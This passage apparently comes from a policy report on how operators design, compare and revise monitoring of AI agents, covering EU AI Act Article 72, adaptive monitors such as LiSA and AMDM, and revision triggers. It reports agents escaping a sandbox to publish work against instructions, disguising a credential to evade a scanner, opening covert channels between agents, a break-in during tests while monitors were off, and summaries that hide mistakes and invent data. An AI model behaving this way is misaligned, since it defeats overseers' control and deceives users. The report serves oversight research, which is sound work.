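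GovAI makes five recommendations, and some of them would still allow comparison if every deployment had its own measures.

| GovAI's recommendation | Comparable between deployments with different measures? |
|---|---|
| 1. Report the share of model outputs that the company monitors, by type of deployment | Mostly, if everyone counts outputs in the same way |
| 2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Only if the attacks are the same or equally hard to detect |
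| 3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | Only under the same condition, and with a shared meaning of "escalate" |
| 4. Report the time between an attack and its detection | Yes, although an acceptable delay for one agent may be too long for another |
| 5. Make synthetic attacks similar to plausible real ones | No, because this requires a judgement about each deployment |

Coverage and delay are the easiest to compare because they don't depend on what the monitor looks for. But the bank could report that its five measures cover every run even though none would detect the stolen password. Coverage figures should therefore come with a list of which checks ran on which activity. Average delays can also mislead because they leave out attacks that nobody detected.

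For the second and third recommendations, every operator could run a shared set of attacks based on the common core and add a set of local violations, such as the unopened passport. Outsiders could compare results on the shared set, but only someone who understands the bank could judge whether its local set is realistic and complete.

None of the five recommendations covers false alarms. A company could get every synthetic attack reviewed by flagging every run for human review, but its reviewers would then have no time to read the runs properly. Operators should also publish how many flags they review and how many prove correct.

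Outsiders could learn more from inside the company. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. In the first pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks examining some of Anthropic's monitoring and found that it missed calls by subagents (agents started by another agent). METR described another flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which suggests that outsiders would not have found it from published figures alone.

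The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments. But monitoring systems change so often that findings soon go out of date, so Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessment may be feasible at a few large AI companies, but it wouldn't be at thousands of banks and dental practices.

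### Who has the knowledge that tailoring needs

An evaluator who visited only the bank would lack some of the necessary information. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses the three roles in the EU AI Act: the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer that uses the system. The platform that hosts the agent is a fourth party. It would be sensible to divide duties among the four according to what each one knows.

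| Party | What it knows best | What it should supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How the model tends to fail | Known failure modes, test results and safeguards in the model itself |
| System provider | The agent's tools, permissions and records | Usable logs, and a monitor that accepts local rules |
| Deployer | Its legal duties, its customers and its normal work | Local facts, thresholds, and people who respond to flags |
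| Platform | What ran on its machines | Logs that the agent cannot alter |

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a model provider can't foresee every risk, because some arise only when an agent uses certain tools in a certain setting. Other risks are more efficient to handle once, in the model, than in every agent built on it. For example, the provider can limit how readily the model reproduces sensitive training data. They also warn that software companies have sometimes shifted risk management to users who had little control over the software. The dental practice would be in that position if its vendor left it to choose the thresholds.

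Even together, the four parties may miss failures that arise when agents from different organisations interact. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) warns that no single organisation's controls can cover such failures.

### What Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up and document a way of monitoring it after it goes on the market (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*). The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, from deployers or other sources, to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, an explanatory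 passage, adds that monitoring should cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant.

The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. *Chapter IX* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act originally required the European Commission to adopt a template for the plan and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to require guidance that includes a template instead, due by 2 September 2027. The Council of the European Union said the proposal allowed more flexibility by no longer prescribing a harmonised plan. A law firm's briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the new template as voluntary.

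Legislators therefore moved towards tailoring, although it makes comparison somewhat harder. However, the provider writes the plan, not the deployer. A provider with a thousand customers may well ask them all for the same summary data, which could leave out the bank's unopened passports. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to monitor high-risk systems according to the provider's instructions and to inform the provider of problems.

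It is unclear when Article 72 starts to apply. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with most duties for those systems, apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and justice, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists the article as applicable to certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. But it is hard to see how a provider could have duties for a high-risk system before the classification rules apply, so the later dates seem more realistic. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

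Many agents will fall outside Article 72. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The email assistant and the coding agent probably are not high-risk, and neither is a bank agent that only checks identity documents. If the bank also used its agent to assess applicants' creditworthiness, the agent would be high-risk. A provision in activeMind.legal's *Article 72* would then let the bank include the plan in monitoring it already carries out under financial law.

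The bank might even become the provider. Under the amended Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known failure modes and allow targeted access for testing, which would give the bank much of the knowledge it needs to tailor its monitoring. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, and the bank would then have to meet the provider's duties without that help.

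Gardhouse and colleagues criticize the Act more broadly for treating an AI system as a product with stable risks and clear boundaries. An agent's risks can change with its tools and surroundings, so a plan that was adequate at launch may soon be out of date. They also argue that regulators can oversee agents only intermittently and lack suitable tools to intervene. Compliance is also hard to measure, because the Act requires accuracy and many agent tasks have no single correct answer. For example, an agent that allocates housing assistance may have to balance efficiency against equity.

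The criticism of intermittent oversight applies more to regulators than to providers, since Article 72 already requires providers to collect data throughout a system's life. The amending law also lets the EU's AI Office check that data by inspecting premises, ordering companies to explain their systems and appointing independent auditors. These powers mainly cover systems whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities would supervise most other systems, including many that banks use.

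### A common format for different measures

Operators could keep their own measures but report on them in the same way. Every report would include coverage, detection delay, the number of flags, the share that proved correct, and results on the shared attacks. The bank would then list its own measures, the loss each is meant to prevent, and its results on local attacks.

The underlying records could have a common format too. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend one that shows which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy protections from the start. Those protections matter for the bank because its logs may contain applicants' passports.

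A common format would also make omissions easier to notice. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that companies explain why they have left out any standard category of evidence, since readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. It also recommends that the detail in each report be proportional to the change in risk since the last one. A dental practice whose agent hasn't changed could update a few numbers, most of which its vendor could supply.

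This compromise keeps most of the accuracy of tailoring and restores some comparability. But regulators couldn't tell from the reports whether a bank chose the right measures. A bank with a weak hazard analysis could report excellent results on a few easy local attacks, while a more thorough bank might look worse because it ran harder tests. Regulators would still need to inspect some operators, and could use the reports to decide which ones. They would also need to keep some of the shared attacks secret, or vendors might train their monitors to recognise little besides those attacks.

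An experiment could show how much inspection is necessary. Researchers would plant a serious weakness in half of perhaps 20 deployments with tailored monitoring, such as a filter that discards real flags or a missing measure for an important hazard. One group of assessors would receive only the standard reports, while another would also have a week with the systems and staff. If the first group found nearly as many weaknesses as the second, the standard reports would be enough for most purposes. If it found far fewer, regulators would do better to pay for inspections than to make the reports longer.

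The researchers should also record how many hours each operator spent on tailoring, and its monitor's recall and false alarm rate before and after. The $100,000 cost of the bank's analysis is an assumption. If the real cost were $10,000, the bank would need to prevent only one or two moderate losses a year to justify it.

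## When and how monitoring should change as agents become more capable

A company that tailors its monitoring will have to repeat some of that work, because its agent will change. A new model may run for longer, use more tools or try approaches that the old one never tried. The company can review its monitoring on a schedule, after an incident, or when it measures a change in the agent's capability. It can also let software adjust the monitor continuously as new data arrive.

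### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model whose safeguards proved inadequate. OpenAI had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company allowed limited internal use under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

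In one test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but it instead followed the instructions of the public project behind the test, which asks for submissions on GitHub. Its isolated environment should have blocked the upload, but after about an hour the model found a weakness and published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cited it. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it.

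In another task, the model tried to obtain other participants' private solutions. When an automatic scanner blocked a credential, the model disguised the credential. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour. Its controls also mostly judged one action at a time, and each step in a long run can look acceptable even if the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

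The company paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, because it had found that its models got worse at this over long runs, and gave users a better view of what a session had done. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

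OpenAI then retested the model with the new safeguards in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

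We can't tell from this account how well the new monitor works, because OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed or how many actions the monitor caught. OpenAI also assigned the severity ratings itself. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on the machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. That may be minor on a research machine, but it would be serious on a bank's payment server.

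The pause worked because few people were using the model and someone was monitoring it. But Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents began using an internal software store to communicate with one another in May, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. The break-in followed later that month, during tests in which the monitors for misaligned behaviour were off.

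A revision trigger could have helped. This is an event, agreed in advance, that obliges the operator to review its monitoring measures. If OpenAI had agreed to review them whenever an unplanned channel between agents appeared, it would have had to look at those tests in May. It is less certain that the review would have prevented the break-in, since someone would still have had to decide to switch the monitors on.

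### What should prompt a review

A review schedule is the easiest arrangement for an outsider to check, because the review either took place or didn't. But vendors don't time their model releases to match it. If a company reviews its measures every January and its vendor replaces the model in February, the company could rely on outdated measures for eleven months. A schedule is more useful for gradual changes that aren't tied to a single event.

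Incidents provide better evidence of what goes wrong. OpenAI found that when a model improved on tests built from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. However, the operator has to notice the incident first. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that, of the six further cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the company discovered one after ten days and another after 22.

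Repairing failures one at a time is also dangerous. The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, argues that a developer who keeps patching the latest issue is "sitting on a time bomb". Each patch removes a visible failure, so the failures that remain may increasingly be ones that nobody has noticed. OpenAI's response to the long-running model partly avoids this problem. Better memory for instructions should prevent many different failures, and the new monitor looks for any attempt to get around a constraint, not just the two methods the model had used.

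A review triggered by a measured change in capability can happen before anything goes wrong. OpenAI now decides what to monitor based on capability. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the company monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It monitors most workloads for models less capable than Astra but more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

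Choosing what to measure is difficult. The long-running model's persistence caused the trouble, and a general score for mathematics or coding might not have revealed it. OpenAI warns that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Operators should therefore watch for changes in the abilities their monitoring depends on. The dental practice can't measure these abilities and may not know when its vendor changes the model, so its contract should at least require the vendor to tell it.

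### What a more capable agent changes

Longer runs affect false alarms as well as misses. Claude Code's monitor has a false alarm rate of about 0.4% per call. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from about 15% in a run of 40 calls to about 80% in a run of 400 (1 − 0.996⁴⁰⁰). A monitor that developers found tolerable on short tasks could interrupt most long ones, even with the same accuracy on each call.

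OpenAI checks its internal coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space, according to NDTV Profit. Because an agent could do a lot during a turn that lasts for hours, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The long-running model spent about an hour looking for a way to publish its work, so checks that frequent would probably have covered part of the attempt before it succeeded.

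New tools can make an existing measure useless. Stein attributes the growing use of action tools mainly to general-purpose ones that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. An agent that controls a browser can make a payment through a series of clicks, and each tool call may show only a position on the screen. If the bank gave its agent a browser, a measure that watched the payment tool would miss payments made this way.

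Operators may also have to review new tools more often. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of the tool servers (programs that offer tools to agents) published in January 2025, and in 62% of those published in February 2026. If agents can create tools for other agents, people may not be able to check every tool. Operators can get some early warning from public collections of tools. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Software tools account for about 90% of downloads, so companies with coding agents will probably face these changes before the bank does.

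Agents that work together may do harm that isn't visible in any single trajectory. In one of the cases Mediafax describes, several agents were preparing a spreadsheet together but couldn't open one another's files because of a faulty set-up, so they uploaded the spreadsheet to a public website to share it. A rule against all communication would have blocked legitimate work, since the agents were supposed to cooperate, but a rule about where company files may go would have caught the leak.

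In another case, agents in separate training runs left notes for one another in the internal software store and used them to improve their answers. OpenAI points out that this can give an agent more computing power than anyone intended and undermines the assumption that runs are independent. Operators also rely on this assumption to estimate how often an agent fails. If 1,000 test runs share notes, a bad idea could spread to hundreds of them, or a good one could hide a weakness that would appear in an agent working alone.

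Written reasoning may also become less reliable evidence, as OpenAI predicts. It was useful with the long-running model, whose reasoning showed that it was trying to get around the scanner. But if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks well behaved, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts.

The summaries that agents write during long runs are a particular weakness for monitoring. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes how instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left notes instructing their later selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Mediafax gives an example in which an agent that couldn't find some historical figures proposed to make up plausible ones and tell the user only if asked. A monitor might notice such a plan by reading the summary, but it could miss the invented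 figures if it trusted the summary as a record of the work.

OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's. The newer model appears to have done it much less often, which suggests that greater capability doesn't always make an agent's writing less honest. But the detection rate would also fall if a model became better at leaving its intentions out of its summaries. Comparing a sample of summaries with the original tool calls can help an operator tell which explanation is right.

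### Turning user reports into rules

Some of the necessary changes are too small and local to justify a full review each. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) lets a monitor learn from its users' corrections without changing the underlying model. Users report actions that the monitor wrongly allowed or refused, and a separate language model periodically turns these reports into plain-language rules, which the monitor consults in similar cases.

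LiSA writes broad rules and, when similar reports conflict, narrower local ones. A broad rule might allow someone in a confidential role to share public information. A local rule might let colleagues share information to coordinate routine work, but not a client's insurance details unless the recipient needs them.

One mistaken report could produce a bad broad rule that affects many later decisions, so LiSA waits for evidence before it uses one. Let s be the number of cases that support a rule and c the number that contradict it. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the rule's true accuracy θ now follows the distribution

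θ ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c).

LiSA takes the value in this distribution that θ has only a small probability δ of falling below, and uses the rule only if this value exceeds a threshold. When nothing contradicts the rule, the value is δ^(1/(s + 1)). With δ at 5%, for example, the value is 0.22 after one supporting case and 0.76 after ten, although the rule has a perfect record in both. Ten supporting cases and one contradiction give 0.66.

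Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful requests to agents. They simulated a series of working days. At the end of each day, they gave the monitor a correction for every case it had got wrong, then tested it on cases it had never seen. The table shows the average F1 on the last day. F1 here combines the scores for allowing and refusing.

| Method | All reports correct | 10% of reports wrong | 20% of reports wrong |
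|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that never changes | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Synapse, which looks up similar past cases | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| ReasoningBank, which writes broad rules only | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

When all reports are correct, much of LiSA's lead comes from its local rules, and its score fell to 93.1 without them. Waiting for evidence before using broad rules matters more when some reports are wrong. With 20% of reports wrong, LiSA scored only 85.4 if it used every broad rule immediately.

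These results come from simulated use, and real reports would probably be less balanced. Users notice when a monitor blocks their work, but they often don't notice when it lets a harmful action through. The bank's staff might report fifty unnecessary blocks but no unopened passports, and the monitor would then learn mainly to allow more. Kim and colleagues simulated wrong reports by reversing labels at random, which doesn't produce this bias. LiSA lets an operator set a higher threshold for rules that permit actions than for rules that forbid them, and the bank should use this option.

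The test cases also stayed the same throughout. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor can learn a workplace's standards from corrections, but not that it can keep up with an agent whose abilities are growing. LiSA could have learned nothing from the long-running model until somebody reported its first unauthorised upload.

### Thresholds that follow recent behaviour

A monitor can also adapt without any reports, by comparing an agent's current behaviour with its recent behaviour. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) proposes Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM), which groups measurements such as delays, costs, errors and user feedback into five scores covering efficiency, robustness, safety, human interaction and economic effects.

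For each score S, AMDM keeps a moving average θ that gives recent values more weight:

θ(t) = λS(t) + (1 − λ)θ(t − 1).

Shukla sets λ to 0.25, so each new value contributes a quarter of the new average. AMDM raises an alarm when the score is more than a chosen number of standard deviations from this average. It also checks whether the five scores form an unusual combination, such as a sudden rise in efficiency together with a fall in safety, even if neither change would trigger an alarm alone.

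Shukla introduced faults into simulated office tasks and compared AMDM with fixed thresholds and with each half of AMDM alone. The results for goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its instructions, are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Time to detect goal drift | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 s | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 s | 2.8% |
| Unusual combinations only | 10.1 s | 3.1% |
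| AMDM | 5.6 s | 0.9% |

The low false alarm rate depends on how much drift the operator is willing to miss. When Shukla set the methods to catch 95% of the simulated faults, AMDM's false alarm rate was 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for fixed thresholds. At that setting, even AMDM's alarms would nearly all be false at a company with few real faults.

Shukla also collected two weeks of logs from a working office assistant, with 8,400 events, but doesn't report separate results for them. Shukla reports that AMDM was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed thresholds across the types of fault, which doesn't match the 6.7-second difference in the paper's figures for goal drift. The results are a reason to try the method, but a company shouldn't expect the same improvement on its own agents.

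### Whether slow drift can come to look normal

A monitor that learns from recent behaviour can come to treat bad behaviour as normal. Suppose a coding agent changes an average of 10 shared files a day, with a standard deviation of 2, and the average then rises by 0.1 a day, reaching 30 after 200 days. A fixed limit set three standard deviations above the original average, at 16 files, would give a persistent warning from about day 60.

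The moving average rises with the agent. If the true level rises by d each day, the average eventually follows it at a distance of

d(1 − λ) / λ.

With λ = 0.25 and d = 0.1, this is only 0.3 files, well below the six needed for an alarm. An unusually busy day might occasionally trigger an alarm, but the drift itself would never cause one. AMDM also calculates the standard deviation from recent data. Over an 80-day window, the drift would increase it from 2 to about 3, so the alarm threshold would rise as the agent moved further from its original behaviour.

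AMDM's check for unusual combinations might still detect something, particularly if it uses a long history, but Shukla doesn't say how quickly older data loses its influence. A smaller λ would make the average follow more slowly, but it would also cause more false alarms when the work changes for good reasons. For example, 30 shared files a day may be perfectly normal if the company has tripled its use of the agent, and the data alone can't show whether that explains the increase.

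AI agents can also treat earlier drift as a guide to what they should do next. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave agents the goal of maximising a fictional investment fund's profits, while simulated messages pressed them to reduce emissions instead. They measured drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / T,

where A is the amount invested in line with the goal, M the amount invested against it, and T the total budget. When the agent invests everything, this equals the share that goes against the goal. An agent with 70% of its money in line with the goal and 30% against it has a drift of 0.3.

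An older model, GPT-4o mini, drifted under this pressure, but all the newer models kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then had newer models take over one of GPT-4o mini's drifted runs for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they started fresh, generally drifted further from the goal. Models that reason before they act did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal.

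Some models understood the goal but didn't undo earlier investments that conflicted with it. In a version where the agent had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit, most of the newer models that took over from GPT-4o mini put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones. A monitor that judged only new purchases would have found little wrong, although much of the fund was still in environmental stocks.

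The study tested agents, not monitors, and its results varied a lot between models and settings. It doesn't prove that an adaptive monitor would accept drift; the arithmetic of moving averages shows that more directly. But it's reasonable to expect a similar weakness in an AI monitor that reads a long trajectory, because it sees the same record of gradual departures as the agent. The experiment is also directly relevant to upgrades. If a company replaces its agent's model halfway through a project and keeps the old working notes, the new model may continue the old one's mistakes, even if it passed every test that started from an empty record.

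A company can reduce both risks by comparing the agent's behavior with two baselines: an adaptive one that detects sudden changes, and a fixed, human-approved one that shows how far the behavior has shifted in total. The adaptive limits can then change freely within a set distance of the approved baseline. If they move beyond it, the company must decide whether the work has changed or the agent has drifted.

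### A revision plan for a coding agent

In this invented example, a software company runs its coding agent for about 2,000 sessions a week. The company watches for deleted shared branches that the user didn't name, disabled branch protection, borrowed logins and unapproved administrator rights. An AI monitor also reads every session. The company agrees on seven triggers for revising this monitoring.

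| Revision trigger | What the company reviews |
|---|---|
| The vendor offers a new model | Every measure, before developers get the model |
| The longest 5% of runs contain twice as many tool calls as at the last review | How often the monitor checks a run and how much of it the monitor reads |
| The agent is due to receive a tool or permission that can change a shared system | The harm that the agent could do with it, and the measures that assume it is absent |
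| Two sessions exchange files or messages through a channel that nobody set up | Which sessions the monitor has to read together |
| In a monthly sample of 100 sessions, at least two summaries hide a mistake | Every measure that relies on the agent's own text |
| One serious incident, or three similar minor ones in a month | The measures that should have caught it, and others that rest on the same assumption |
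| Six months pass without a review | All the measures, and 200 randomly chosen sessions that raised no flag |

The company can check whether a threshold is sensible by calculating how often it would be crossed. If each session has one summary and 2.15% of summaries hide a mistake, as in GPT-5.6 Sol's training, a sample of 100 would trigger a review in about 64% of months. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.27%, it would trigger one in about 3% of months. The threshold therefore separates these two rates fairly well, if reviewers recognise the hidden mistakes.

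Each trigger also needs an owner, a deadline and an interim rule. The head of security has ten working days to complete a review. Until the review is complete, developers keep using the old model and any new tool stays off. If runs have already become longer, the monitor pauses each one at the old limit until the user decides whether to continue.

Now suppose the vendor offers a model that can work for hours. The losses in the company's hazard analysis stay the same, because losing a colleague's code is as bad as before, but the company has to redo the list of ways the agent could cause them. The company had assumed that the agent stops when a system refuses it, so the monitor only recorded refusals. The new model may keep trying, so the company adds a measure that pauses the session if the agent reaches the same system by a route that its owner doesn't offer. It also starts the new model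 with fresh working notes, so the model doesn't inherit the old one's drift.

The company then runs old trajectories through the new measures. Its archive contains 60 runs with known violations and 2,000 ordinary ones.

| | Old measures | New measures |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, of 60 | 45 (75%) | 54 (90%) |
| Ordinary runs flagged, of 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 30 (1.5%) |

The new measures flag 12 violations that the old ones missed, but they also miss three that the old ones caught, which the totals don't show. The company should find out why before it switches, because those three may involve a kind of harm that the new measures don't cover. The new measures also raise about ten more false alarms a week, which the company's reviewers can handle.

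The company also withholds 20 of the 60 violations from the people who write the new measures. Anyone can write a rule that catches an incident they have studied, so only the 20 unseen cases show whether the rules catch other violations. If the new measures flag 18 of them, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident has a similar weakness, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation of it.

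Old recordings can't show what the new model will do, because the old model made the choices in them. The company also has to put the new model into the old situations, as OpenAI did. OpenAI cautions that the model may not misbehave the same way each time, so a run without misbehavior could be luck. The company can run each situation ten times. If the model misbehaves in 20% of attempts, there is about an 89% chance that it will misbehave at least once in ten independent attempts.

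The simulation may also affect the result. OpenAI uses a language model to imitate the replies of an agent's tools, and a capable agent may notice inconsistencies and realise that it is in a test. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is meant to check respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although it had expected them to behave better in tests. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the replay remains useful for comparing the old model with the new one. After the replay, the company gives the new model to ten developers for two weeks, with cautious settings, before anyone else can use it.

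If every review adds measures, they accumulate, and each one costs money and raises false alarms. But a measure that has found nothing for a long time may still be necessary. If the check for borrowed logins finds none in 13 weeks, or 26,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 26,000 sessions, or about 12 borrowed logins a year.

The company therefore retires a measure only if the harm has become impossible or another measure covers it. For example, if the code server begins to refuse all deletions of shared branches, the monitor only has to confirm that this protection is still on. To test a replacement measure, the company plants 60 varied violations and requires the replacement to catch all of them, along with every past case that the old measure caught. Even a replacement that passes could still miss up to about 5% of violations, so the old measure keeps running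 for three more months without sending alerts. If the old measure records a violation that the replacement missed, the company puts it back into use. Otherwise, the head of security switches it off and writes down which change to the agent or its tools would require switching it back on.
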